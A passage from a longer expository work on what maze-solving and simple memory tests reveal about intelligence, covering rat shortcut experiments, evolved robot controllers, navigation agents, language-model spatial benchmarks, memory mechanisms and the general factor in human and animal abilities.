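How much a map helps an agent depends on its environment. In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that left home each day to find food on a grid. It could see only the cells next to it, and some of the barriers moved overnight. Always moving closer to the food led into dead ends, so their simple agent also made some random moves. Agents that remembered what they had seen and used it to plan routes could need less than a twentieth as many steps as the simple agent. Their advantage grew with the distance to the food and the number of barriers,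 as long as the barriers did not move too often and the agent was not too unsure of its position. In a small, open maze, a map brings little benefit, so neither evolution nor training is likely to produce one.

### Tolman's shortcut

The shortcut test comes from the psychologist Edward Tolman. Many of his contemporaries explained learning as the formation of habitual responses to stimuli, while Tolman thought a rat could learn to expect food at a particular place. Both accounts can explain why a rat runs down a familiar path to food. So Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, blocked the familiar path to see which way the rats would go instead.

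Tolman and colleagues trained 56 rats to cross a round table and follow a path with several right-angled turns to a food box. The only lamp in the room stood just behind the box. Each rat had made the whole trip five times before the test. The researchers then blocked the path, removed the box and arranged 18 straight paths around the table. Path 6 ended about 4 inches from where the box had been.

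Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) took path 6. Only 12 of the paths were full length and counted toward the result, so about four rats would have taken path 6 by chance.

The rats may simply have run toward the lamp. Tolman and colleagues replied that a rat drawn to the light should have found the paths on either side of path 6 nearly as attractive, since they were only 10 degrees away. Only five rats took either one. They concluded that the rats used the lamp as a landmark for the food's location. The argument is reasonable, but testing some rats without the lamp would have been more convincing.

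Later experimenters have mostly failed to reproduce the result. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 experiments from 13 published studies, including Tolman's. The subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred paths next to the trained route, and in 26% they had no preference. They headed for the light in only 6%, so the light probably doesn't explain Tolman's result on its own. No other difference that Duvelle and Grieves examined fully explains it either. They call the experiment a poor standalone demonstration of map-based navigation.

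People can fail the test too. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson (2018) had volunteers explore a virtual copy of the maze with no distinctive cue near the goal, and the volunteers did not choose the corridor that led most directly to the goal. Since people can draw maps of places they know well, failing to take a shortcut after a little practice is weak evidence that an animal or machine cannot form a map.

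### A robot that went home to recharge

In the 1990s, Floreano and Mondada evolved neural networks directly on a Khepera, the kind of robot Jakobi used, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*. The arena measured 40 by 45 cm and had a black patch in one corner, under a tower of lamps. The robot's simulated battery lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, on a full charge and recharged instantly on the patch.

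The fitness function rewarded speed and keeping away from walls, but not finding the patch or spending time on it. Recharging helped only because it gave the robot more time to earn points, up to a limit of 150 steps.

After ten days and 240 generations, the best robot drove around the arena and returned to the patch when about a tenth of its charge remained. It avoided the patch when its battery was full and drove straight there when it was nearly empty. It missed from a few starting positions, by 3 cm at most. The experiment showed that selection could produce a useful skill that was not specified in the fitness function, although the experimenters had designed an arena where the skill would be an advantage.

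Floreano and Mondada also credited the robot with an internal map. One of its five hidden neurons responded differently in different parts of the arena, and its pattern changed when the robot faced the other way. They compared this neuron to place cells, neurons in a rat's brain that fire when the rat is in a particular spot.

The experiment's controls suggest a simpler explanation than a stored map. With the lamps off, the robot spent its last 18 steps driving in a circle, so it probably needed the light to get home. The experimenters also held the network's memory signals constant while recording the supposed map, so the neuron's activity could depend only on what the robot was sensing at that moment. Because the brightness of the light and the distance to the walls vary from place to place, the recordings don't show that the robot had stored a map. Simulated evolution has even produced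 homing in a Khepera controller with no memory connections.

The skill did not carry over well to a harder arena. When Floreano and Mondada added small obstacles from the start of evolution, the robots never learned to recharge regularly. Adding them only after the robots could find the patch worked slightly better, but after almost 1,000 hours, the best robots could reach the patch from only a few starting positions.

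### Controllers tested in other mazes

Selecting a controller in one maze and testing it in others can rule out memorized turns. The novelty search robots described in the previous section solved the same maze they had evolved in, so their success could not rule out memorization.

*Evolving Indoor Navigational Strategies Using Gated Recurrent Units In NEAT* (2019) reports a broader test, which used NEAT, the evolutionary method Lehman and Stanley used, to evolve controllers for simulated two-wheeled robots. On a test set of 209 indoor mazes, these controllers outperformed I-Bug, a hand-written algorithm designed to work on real robots. Networks with extra memory units performed even better.

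Success at navigation is good evidence of a method that works across many mazes, but it doesn't show that the agent builds a map. I-Bug builds no map and still copes with mazes that its designers never saw. Nor is the score evidence of ability at tasks other than mazes.

Even similar agents evolved for the same task can solve it in different ways. In *Fundamental Vision-Based Navigation Algorithms* (2024), simulated agents that evolved to return by sight to a valuable place used three distinct kinds of algorithm, which the paper calls indirect sequential, biased diffusion and direct pathing. Recording only whether an agent arrived would not show which kind it used.

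### Near-perfect navigation, with a position sensor

Reinforcement learning produced much better navigators. In point-goal navigation, an agent starts in an unfamiliar building and has to reach a spot given as coordinates, such as 5 m ahead and 3 m to the left. Researchers often score it by success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = average of (S × shortest route ÷ route taken)

S is 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. In the example maze, an agent that kept walking the 8 m route after the door opened a 4 m route would score 50%.

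In 2019 Erik Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal in simulated copies of real buildings. It had a camera that also measured depth, and a sensor that always gave its exact position and heading. After 2.5 billion training steps, which they equated to 80 years of human experience, it reached the goal in more than 99% of attempts in buildings it had not seen, usually by a route close to the shortest.

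The agent depended heavily on the position sensor. In 2022 Ruslan Partsey and colleagues tested agents with noisy cameras and unreliable movement. With a perfect position sensor, an agent still succeeded 99.8% of the time, but without one the best published result was 71.7%. The team raised the success rate without the sensor to 94% by training a separate network to estimate the agent's movement from its camera images, which is a form of path integration. The near-perfect score therefore measured how well an agent finds its way around obstacles when it always knows where it is.

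Some of the skill carried over to other tasks, though these were also navigation tasks. With further training, the 2019 agent learned to explore buildings and to get as far as possible from its starting point, and it did better than agents built on a standard image-recognition network. Researchers later moved on to finding named objects and following instructions, and increasingly started with models already trained on images and text.

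### Maps inside trained networks

Researchers can look inside a trained network for signs of a map, which is harder to do with a rat. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to work out its position in a simulated room from its speed and turning. About a quarter of the units in one layer came to respond at regularly spaced points across the floor, as grid cells do in the brains of mammals. An agent built on this network found goals in unfamiliar mazes better than comparison agents and took shortcuts when doors opened.

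Networks can learn path integration without developing the grid pattern. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues trained more than 11,000 networks in 2022, and most learned to track their position. Only about a tenth of those developed grid-like units, and whether they did depended on specific design choices. An agent's success at path integration therefore doesn't show that it works like a mammal's brain.

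In 2023 Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents that could sense only their own movement. These agents could not recognize landmarks or follow a gradient, such as a scent, which are two alternatives to using a map. They still reached about 95% of goals in new buildings, often by following walls, and their memories held information from roughly 1,000 steps earlier.

The researchers then tested what was in the memory. They gave its contents at the end of one agent's trip to a second agent about to make the same trip, and the second agent skipped the first one's detours. A separate network could also reconstruct part of the building's floor plan from the memory alone. These results are much stronger evidence of a map than a successful trip, because wall-following and a running total of movements would not have enabled the second agent to skip the detours. The memory tended to lose the places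 that the agent had explored unnecessarily.

### Language models fail the animals' tests

Language models, by contrast, learn mainly from text and images that people produced. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the models' sense of space with SPACE, a benchmark based on classic experiments with animals and people. In its large-scale tasks, a model watches a walkthrough of an unfamiliar environment and then must answer questions about it or find its way through it. In the shortcut task, the walkthrough takes a roundabout route, and the model must find a more direct one.

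The table gives the results for GPT-4o, one of the best models tested. The last two rows are SPL scores, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Chance | GPT-4o, first-person images | GPT-4o, overhead view as text | People, first-person images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction to a landmark | 25 | 32 | 29 | 83 |
| Distances to landmarks | 25 | 37 | 33 | 83 |
| Choosing the correct map | 25 | 33 | 47 | 97 |
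| Retracing the route | 0 | 7 | 28 | – |
| Finding a shortcut | 0 | 6 | 27 | – |

The models still did badly when a text version of the overhead view removed the need to interpret pictures. GPT-4o also completed only 22% of text mazes, although the text showed the whole maze at once. A separate check indicated that the models could read the inputs correctly.

General forgetfulness doesn't explain the scores either. When asked in text for the order in which a series of blocks had been tapped, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97.5% of the time. The same models could therefore retain a short spatial sequence, even though they could not work out how the parts of a building fitted together.

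### Exploring without a guide

Models improved quickly over the next year, but mostly when they received the layout in words. *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three connected rooms containing 12 objects. A model chose where to go and which way to look for up to 20 steps, and decided when to stop. It then answered questions such as what it would see from a given spot. In another condition, instead of exploring, the model received a record of a simple program's exploration.

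| Average score (%) | Text, own exploration | Text, program's record | Images, own exploration | Images, program's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72 | 90 | 46 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82 | 87 | 57 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66 | 74 | 30 | 43 |
| People | 87 | – | 96 | – |

The human figures are rough because only three people took part, but the gap between people and models with images is too large to dismiss. The people also needed about 10 steps with images, while the three models took between 14 and 20.

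Exploring made the task harder for every model. GPT-5.2 tended to go through each new door before it had finished looking around the room. A model that answers questions well about a layout someone else has explored may therefore do worse when it has to explore the layout itself.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 95% when Zhang and colleagues gave them a correct map. Their main difficulty was making a map themselves. They often misjudged which way an object was facing when working from images, and they sometimes later replaced a correct position with a wrong one.

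Another test used changes like those to the example maze. After a model had explored, the experimenters moved or turned four objects without telling it and let it look again. With text, GPT-5.2 identified the changed objects almost perfectly. With images, it scored 68% for objects that had moved and 14% for objects that had turned. It often kept reporting an object's old direction after seeing the new one.

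Navigation performance also depends heavily on the format of a model's memory. In *Thinking on Maps*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents explore simplified street maps of 15 cities. How the agents explored had little effect on the accuracy of their later answers. They planned routes much better when their memory was an ordered record of the trip or a network of connected places. Scores also leveled off among newer and larger models, which Wei and colleagues took as a sign that larger models alone would not solve the problem.

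All these results come from models released by the end of 2025, and later models have done far better at related tasks. To finish Pokémon FireRed, GPT-5.6 Sol had to find its way around a large world of towns and caves, and the ARC-AGI-3 games that GPT-6.2 Astra mastered often involve steering an object around a grid. So "near chance" no longer fairly describes the best models on flat, grid-like layouts. Neither task tests whether a model can build a map of several rooms from first-person pictures, where Gemini 3 Pro trailed people by 39 points. It is unclear how much of that gap remains.

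### What a solved maze is worth

How much successful navigation shows about an agent depends almost entirely on the controls. In the example maze, agents with and without a map all find the food, so finding it is no evidence of a map (the likelihood ratio is 1). If the agent starts somewhere new, with no smell to follow, and still picks the right door out of several, the ratio is much higher. A memory that improves another agent's route is even better evidence. But even convincing evidence of a map shows only that the agent can represent space.

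Success at navigation has some value for predicting success at other spatial tasks. In Theory of Space, models that built a more accurate map from images tended to answer more questions correctly, with correlations of 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro. The evidence that navigation predicts non-spatial abilities is weak. The 2019 point-goal agent navigated almost perfectly but could not answer a simple question in English. GPT-4o could write software but performed close to chance at pointing to a landmark.

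In people, by contrast, Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that losing one's sense of direction can signal wider mental decline. They also warn against assuming that an AI system with a particular skill has the other abilities that accompany that skill in people. Performance on a varied set of tasks, such as the Animal-AI tests, might predict more than performance in a single maze.

The best case for constructive value comes from neuroscience. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, review evidence that the brain uses its navigation circuits for much more than finding the way:

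- When rats adjust the pitch of a sound, some of the neurons that normally respond to places respond to particular pitches.
- When macaques choose between rewards that differ in size and probability, their brain activity has a grid-like pattern, as if they were moving across a map of possible rewards.
- When people compare fictional characters by competence and popularity, brain scans show a similar pattern.

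Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that evolution may have reused circuits for physical space to support memory, planning and abstract thought. If so, solving a maze could be a step toward general intelligence, at least for an agent that uses an internal map, whereas an agent that only follows walls would have no comparable circuits to reuse.

The similar pattern of activity suggests that abstract thought grew out of navigation but does not prove it, and language models reached advanced mathematics in another way. Nor does the similarity show that a trained or evolved network could reuse its map as a brain might. The 2019 agent's skills carried over to exploring and fleeing, but these also involve moving through buildings. A more informative experiment would test whether a network that had learned to map mazes could learn to order sounds by pitch, or to rank people by competence, faster than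 a network that had learned to solve the same mazes by following walls.

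## What does passing a simple memory test show?

An agent has to remember a map to plan a route from it. The standard memory tests for evolved and trained agents require far less, often just remembering one fact for a few seconds, and agents can pass them with surprisingly simple mechanisms.

### Three standard tests

In Jakobi's corridor, a robot must turn toward a lamp it has already passed. This is a delayed response task, which psychologists use to study short-term memory. In *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, Ziemke and Thieme ran six versions with a simulated Khepera robot. In the simplest, the robot turns toward the side where the light was, and in another it turns away from that side. Two versions have a second junction, with a light before each. In the last two, the robot passes both lights before it reaches the first junction, so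 it has to remember two facts at once and keep them in order.

The second standard test is a T-maze with no light. One arm holds a large reward and the other a small one. The agent makes many trips, and the experimenter occasionally swaps the rewards. The agent can't know in advance which arm is better, so it has to try one, remember what it found and change its choice after a swap.

In delayed matching to sample, an animal sees a sample, such as a blue disc, and after a delay must choose the blue disc over a yellow one. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to do this in a small Y-shaped maze. Bees trained with colors could then match striped patterns, and bees trained with smells could match colors. They had apparently learned a general rule, to choose whatever was the same as the sample. A test that only ever uses two samples can't show this, because an agent could pass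 it by storing one bit and following two fixed rules, one for blue and one for yellow.

### One neuron is enough

A network can store one bit in a single artificial neuron that feeds its output back to itself. Call the output x, and suppose the network updates it at every step like this:

new x = tanh(w × x + c)

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The weight w is the strength of the neuron's connection to itself. The input c comes from the light sensors and is +2 while a lamp shines from the left, −2 while one shines from the right and 0 in the dark. In the table, x starts at 0 and a lamp shines on the robot from the left for one step.

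| Steps since the lamp | x when w = 2 | x when w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| 1 | 0.959 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 0.958 | 0.220 |
| 5 | 0.958 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.958 | 0.001 |

With a weight of 2, the neuron's own output keeps it switched on, and x stays near 0.96 however long the corridor is. With a weight of 0.5, the trace roughly halves at every step, so it has almost vanished after ten steps, or one second for Jakobi's robot. Any weight above 1 gives the neuron two lasting states, while at 1 or below x always fades toward zero. With a weight of 2, a lamp on the right would have left x near −0.96. If a positive x slows the left wheel at the junction and a negative x slows the right wheel, the robot turns the correct way every time.

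The stronger weight also protects the memory from noise. With x at 0.96, a stray one-step input has to be below about −1.9 to flip it. Kim found a similar benefit in controllers with a few internal states. When evolution could set a separate light threshold for each state, the reading that switched a controller into a state was no longer enough to switch it back, which filtered out some of the noise.

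A real lamp on the right gives an input of −2, which flips the neuron. The neuron therefore always holds the side of the last lamp, so it fails the two-lamp corridor, where only the first lamp counts.

The maze with swapped rewards requires no more storage than the corridor, because the agent only has to store which arm to visit next. It can return to the same arm after a large reward and switch after a small one. Living neurons can do more. Soltoggio and colleagues cite work from 1983 showing that a single neuron can learn to associate two events by changing the strength of its connections.

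### Keeping the memory somewhere else

A robot that is free to steer may not need even one neuron for memory, because it can store the cue in its own position by using the wall-following trick that Kim had to block. Suppose the corridor is 20 cm wide and the lamp is on the left. A Khepera is about 5.5 cm across, so if it drives 3 cm from the left wall, it is 11.5 cm from the right wall, beyond the reach of its infrared sensors. At the junction, its sensors detect a wall only on the left, and following that wall takes it into the left arm.

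Evolution is good at finding this kind of solution. In *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2016) evolved robots to solve a double T-maze with a delay. The robots always came to store information in their relation to their surroundings, which Carvalho and Nolfi call cognitive offloading. Robots that had this shortcut went on more easily to strategies that also used internal states, so offloading helped internal memory evolve rather than preventing it.

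Ziemke and Thieme's robots instead stored the cue in connection weights. Their controller has two linked networks. The first turns sensor readings into wheel speeds, and the second can replace the first one's weights, but only when a decision unit switches on. After a light on the left, the robot can switch to weights that make it turn left at the next opening, so no neuron has to stay active in the meantime. Researchers usually think of activity as short-term memory and weights as long-term memory, but this robot holds a short-term memory in its weights.

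A correct turn at the junction therefore doesn't show where the memory is, or even that it is inside the robot. In *Memory-Enhanced Evolutionary Robotics*, Hartland, Bredeche and Sebag used a maze that in principle requires a robot to count a little. They needed an elaborate set-up to keep the robots from evolving reflexes that imitated counting.

### Why evolution settles for a habit

One bit of memory is enough to solve the maze with swapped rewards, yet evolution often fails to produce an agent that uses it. An example with invented numbers shows why. An agent makes 100 trips through the maze, where a large reward is worth 1 point and a small one 0.1. The large reward is on the left for the first 50 trips and on the right for the rest. Every agent goes left on its first trip.

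| What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|
| Always goes left | 55.0 |
| Changes arms after every trip | 55.0 |
| Changes arms after a large reward, stays after a small one | 11.8 |
| Stays after a large reward, changes arms after a small one | 99.1 |

Suppose the population consists of agents that always go left. A mutant that can change arms but ignores the reward gains nothing. A mutant that responds to the reward in the wrong way does far worse than its parents, so selection by score would discard it, even though reversing one connection might turn it into the best agent in the table.

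The advantage of learning also shrinks if the rewards rarely move. If the swap came after trip 90, always going left would score 91, only about 8 points less than perfect learning. Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues (2009), in *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn*, argue that when learning adds so little, evolution is likely to settle on a fixed habit, because a good habit raises the score sooner. They tested this in a T-maze they could make more or less deceptive. Novelty search did significantly better than selection by score because it keeps agents that learn badly, since they still behave differently from agents that don't learn at all.

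A follow-up, *Evolving plastic neural networks with novelty search* (2010), found the same trap in several other tasks where an agent has to learn from rewards. It also identified behaviors that could serve as steps toward learning, which novelty search kept and selection by score missed.

Lehman and Miikkulainen (2014), in *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors*, extended the argument from learning to memory and communication. They adapted one T-maze in three ways:

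- Communication: at the end of a trip, the agent can send a signal, which the agent on the next trip receives before it sets off. The network's activity resets between trips, so the signal is the only thing that carries over.
- Memory: before it moves, the agent receives the signal A or B and then X or Y. The reward is on the left after A and X, and on the right after any other pair.
- Learning: the agent can change its own connection weights after each trip, and the changes last for the whole evaluation.

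In the memory version, if the four pairs are equally common, an agent that ignores the signals and always goes right will be correct 75% of the time. An agent that stores the first signal but never combines it with the second can't beat 75% either. Storing the signal doesn't improve the agent's score until the agent also consults it at the right moment and responds in the right way. Communication has the same problem, since a signal is useless without a receiver that understands it.

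Selection by score mostly produced agents that always went the same way, and it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Novelty search succeeded about 79% of the time at communication, 81% at memory and 57% at learning. The ancestors of its successful agents often had lower scores than their own parents. One useful step toward communication, for instance, was going to the opposite arm after certain signals.

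Both methods could draw on the same ingredients for memory, so the failures under selection by score show that the search didn't put those ingredients together, not that the networks were incapable of remembering.

### Evolving a signal for when to learn

In a plastic network, connections keep changing while the agent acts, and they have to change at the right times. A common learning rule strengthens the connection between two neurons that are active together. On its own, this rule would strengthen the connections that produced a left turn whether or not the agent found anything there.

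Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*, let evolution add a second type of neuron that controls how much other neurons learn. In a simplified form, the rule is:

change in weight = m × η × (sender's output) × (receiver's output)

The learning rate η sets the usual size of a change, and m is the signal from the modulatory neurons. Suppose η is 0.1, the sending neuron's output is 1 and the receiving neuron's is 0.8. The weight stays the same when m is 0, rises by 0.08 when m is 1, and falls by 0.08 when m is −1. An agent could keep m at zero on an ordinary trip and make it negative after a disappointing one, which would weaken the connection that produced the last turn.

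Dopamine seems to play a similar role when monkeys learn from rewards. In the T-maze experiments, the networks evolved to include modulatory neurons even though they didn't have to, and populations with access to these neurons learned better than those without.

An agent that adjusts quickly after a swap may only be choosing between two behaviors that evolution built in, because the large reward has been in one of the same two arms for thousands of generations. In 2013 Paul Tonelli and Jean-Baptiste Mouret tested for a more general ability to learn. Their networks had to learn which of four responses to give to each of four stimuli, which allows 256 sets of pairings. They used only some of these sets during evolution, so they could test the networks on the others. Networks with more regular wiring tended to be better at learning sets that were new to their lineage. Learning a new set is much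 better evidence of an ability to learn than adjusting to another swap in a T-maze, although the new sets have the same form as those used during evolution.

### Four abilities called memory

The word "memory" covers several abilities, and a simple test usually involves only one or two of them. The table uses the example of a household robot.

| Ability | Example | Cheapest way to manage it | Test that would expose the shortcut |
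|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a cue | Going to the door that someone just pointed at | One self-exciting neuron | Add a second cue that doesn't count |
| Learning a rule within a lifetime | Working out how this family sorts its laundry | Picking from a few built-in rules | Use rules unlike those in its evolution or training |
| Storing new knowledge for good | Knowing next month where the cups belong | Writing it in a file | Move the cups, and see which answer it gives later |
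| Knowing what is worth storing | Keeping a note that a guest is allergic to nuts | Storing everything | Limit the storage, and keep the later questions secret |

In people, illness or injury can remove one of these abilities and leave others intact. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, the patient known as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterward he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. But he could still repeat a short string of digits, and his IQ was 112. He also got better from day to day at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though he didn't remember practicing.

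H.M. also took a delayed matching test, and his results depended on the type of sample. In 1968 Murray Sidman and colleagues reported that he could match groups of three letters after 40 seconds, presumably by repeating them to himself. He began to fail after about 5 seconds when the samples were ellipses, which are hard to put into words. An experimenter who had used only letters would have concluded that his memory for samples was fine.

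Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, sort the memory of language-model agents in a similar way. Working memory holds what the current task needs, episodic memory records particular events, semantic memory holds general facts, and procedural memory holds reusable skills. They also separate memory inside the model, such as its weights, from external memory, such as a database. This is especially useful for judging a test, because storing something in a database is a very different achievement from learning it, even when both lead to the same answer.

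### Recurrent networks and transformers

Trained agents mostly remember cues in one of two ways. A recurrent network carries a fixed-size summary from each step to the next, like the self-exciting neuron but with many more units. A transformer, the design behind most language models, keeps recent observations in its context window and can look back at any of them.

In 2019 Meire Fortunato and colleagues at DeepMind published a set of memory tasks, some borrowed from psychology, and tested agents on versions that differed from the ones in training. An agent trained on short lists, for example, might be tested on longer ones. POPGym, which Steven Morad and colleagues released in 2023, compares 13 kinds of memory on 15 kinds of task. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of recurrent network, did best overall.

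Transformers do better than GRUs on some memory tasks and worse on others. In one task from Memory Gym, by Marco Pleines and colleagues, the agent sees a list of movements and then has to carry them out in order. A transformer did better than a GRU when the list had a fixed length, but the GRU did much better in an endless version, where the list keeps growing as in the party game "I packed my bag".

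Tianwei Ni and colleagues used two T-mazes in 2023 to separate remembering a cue from learning to look for one. In the first, the agent sees the cue at the start and needs it at the end of the corridor. Transformers could solve this with 1,500 steps between seeing the cue and using it. In the second, the agent has to take a short detour in the wrong direction to see the cue, and the reward for doing so comes only at the far end. Here the transformers had no advantage over recurrent networks, so their ability to remember the cue did not help them learn that it was worth the detour.

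The 1,500-step result is also less impressive than it sounds. In 2024 Egor Cherepanov and colleagues pointed out that if the context window covers the whole corridor, the cue is still in the window when the agent reaches the junction. Only a corridor longer than the window tests whether the agent can carry information forward.

### A tour of twenty houses

A language-model agent eventually fills its context window, and what it learns during a task does not normally change its weights. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Developers usually respond by adding an external memory store.

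In *eMEM*, Rasheed and Kabtoul (2026) built such a store for robots, along with a test called eMEM-Bench, which they adapted from research on human memory. The store files each observation by meaning, place and time. They recorded tours of 20 simulated houses and fed the recordings into the store. An agent based on Qwen 3.6, an openly available model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, then searched the store to answer 988 questions. A second language model marked the answers.

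| What the agent had to do | Questions | Score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Reject an object that would fit the room but was not there | 60 | 86.7 |
| Say which of two similar houses an object was in | 53 | 71.7 |
| Recall a full memory from a partial description | 73 | 79.5 |
| Say which of its perception systems reported something | 70 | 78.6 |
| Answer for the place where it is now | 136 | 63.8 |
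| Recall one house after touring another | 62 | 69.4 |
| Say when in a series of tours an object first appeared | 54 | 69.4 |
| Recognize objects after one hour to one simulated year | 480 | 89.1 |

The agent scored 80.8 overall, but nearly half of the questions came from the last row, where it did best. Weighting the eight rows equally gives a score of 76.

Half of the questions in the last row were about objects that were not in the house, which is a good control because an agent that always answered yes would have been right only half the time. The agent wrongly said yes to about 15.5% of the absent objects. It recognized the objects it had seen just as well after a simulated year as after an hour, but Rasheed and Kabtoul designed the system to do this, and any working database should be able to. A person who remembered a house perfectly after a year would have an exceptional memory, but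 the same result from a stored record mainly shows that the record survived and the agent could find it.

The design of the store still made a big difference. On a smaller set of questions, the full system averaged 80.7, while the same language model with only a plain text search and timestamps averaged 61.6. No design was best at everything. A simple chronological log scored 84.6 on questions about the order of events, compared with 69.2 for the full system, although there were only 13 such questions.

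Rasheed and Kabtoul list as a limitation that their system gives all old observations equal weight when it condenses them, regardless of which are most worth storing. If a robot spends 20 minutes in a kitchen and 30 seconds in a bathroom, the summary mentions only the kitchen. Once the system deletes the original observations, the robot has no record of the bathroom. A person would probably remember an unfamiliar room better than another minute in the kitchen.

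Agents also struggle to replace old knowledge. MemoryAgentBench, which Yuanzhe Hu, Yu Wang and Julian McAuley released in 2025, separately tests whether an agent can find a stored fact, learn from examples, understand a long history and discard outdated facts. No system they tried did well on all four. When a question combined several facts and some had changed, the systems got fewer than one in ten right. Those models are now old, and the one in eMEM-Bench is small, so neither test shows how well the leading models of late 2026 manage their memories. Huang and colleagues report that developers used to write rules by hand for what to keep and what to drop, but increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models to decide.

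### Too easy to pass, but worth failing

Passing the corridor test provides almost no evidence of general intelligence. A neuron with one connection to itself can pass, and so can a robot that follows the wall. Harder versions provide better evidence, but each has its own shortcut, and agents evolved or trained on the test itself are likely to find it.

Failing a simple memory test can matter much more than passing one, because many other abilities depend on memory. An agent that can't remember a cue can't follow a two-part instruction, compare two prices or notice that it is walking in circles. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games once it could retain more of its earlier work.

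Failing a memory test does not show that an agent lacks other abilities. Astra could evidently reason about the games all along. H.M. would have failed any test of storing new facts permanently. He couldn't build on the previous day's experience or live on his own, but few people would say that he lacked general intelligence. Whether a machine with the same memory deficit has human-level intelligence depends on the definition.

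Simple memory tasks have also helped researchers develop useful systems. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network whose units keep their own values. Gates control when a unit stores something new and when it affects the rest of the network. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested it on artificial problems, such as recalling a symbol after 1,000 steps of distraction. These problems were no closer to everyday intelligence than the T-maze is, but by 2016 Google was using LSTM networks to translate between languages.

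Most language model developers have since moved to transformers, which can easily retain a cue as long as it fits in the context window. The remaining gaps are in storing new knowledge permanently and choosing what to store, and a T-maze with one lamp tests neither. A comparably simple test of these abilities would show the agent many facts, give it room to store only a few, and not reveal until later which ones it needed.

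## Do simple abilities and general ability go together?

Solving a T-maze would be better evidence of general intelligence if the agents that solved it also tended to do well on other tasks. Researchers can check this without agreeing on what intelligence is. They can give many agents the same varied tasks and test whether the scores are correlated. Psychologists have done this with people for more than a century.

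### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects seemed to have little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern in almost every kind of mental test. Researchers measure this pattern with the correlation coefficient r, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together along an exact straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and −1 when one falls along an exact straight line as the other rises.

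Here are invented scores for five people on two tests.

| Person | Vocabulary | Puzzles | Vocabulary minus average | Puzzles minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | −4 | −1 | 4 |
| B | 12 | 5 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| C | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 16 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 18 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The products add up to 12, the squared vocabulary differences to 40, and the squared puzzle differences to 10, so r = 12 ÷ √(40 × 10) = 0.6.

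Suppose a third test, of memory for digits, correlates 0.48 with vocabulary and 0.45 with puzzles. A factor analyst looks for a single hidden score that could produce all three correlations. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the hidden score, and multiplying the loadings of two tests should give the correlation between them. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.75 for puzzles and 0.6 for digits work here, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variation that goes with the hidden score. The three squares average 0.52, so one factor accounts for about half of the variation. (Three tests are too few to show that one factor is enough, because it nearly always fits.)

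When people take a set of cognitive tests, the general factor, g, typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in their scores, so a person's score on one test is a rough guide to their scores on the others. The CHC-based scores for AI systems rest on the same kind of analysis.

The factor describes differences between people, and it need not correspond to any one thing in a person's head. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed this in 1916. If the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random 50 of them, two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5, although none of the abilities is general. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation, in which separate abilities strengthen one another as they develop. For example, a child with a large vocabulary gets more out of a mathematics lesson.

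A correlation across people may not hold within one person. Fast typists generally make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but any typist who speeds up will make more. Similarly, people with better memories tend to reason better, but the patient H.M. lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery while his reasoning stayed largely intact.

### The dispute over other animals

If one factor also accounts for much of the variation in the abilities of mice or chimpanzees, a maze score might be a fair guide to an animal's other abilities. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including mazes, and found that a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation, which is close to the human figure.

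In 2010, Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children and found no general factor. In both groups, spatial ability formed a separate factor, which suggests that mazes may be a poor test of general ability. But in 2014, William Hopkins and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 99 chimpanzees and found a general component that was partly heritable.

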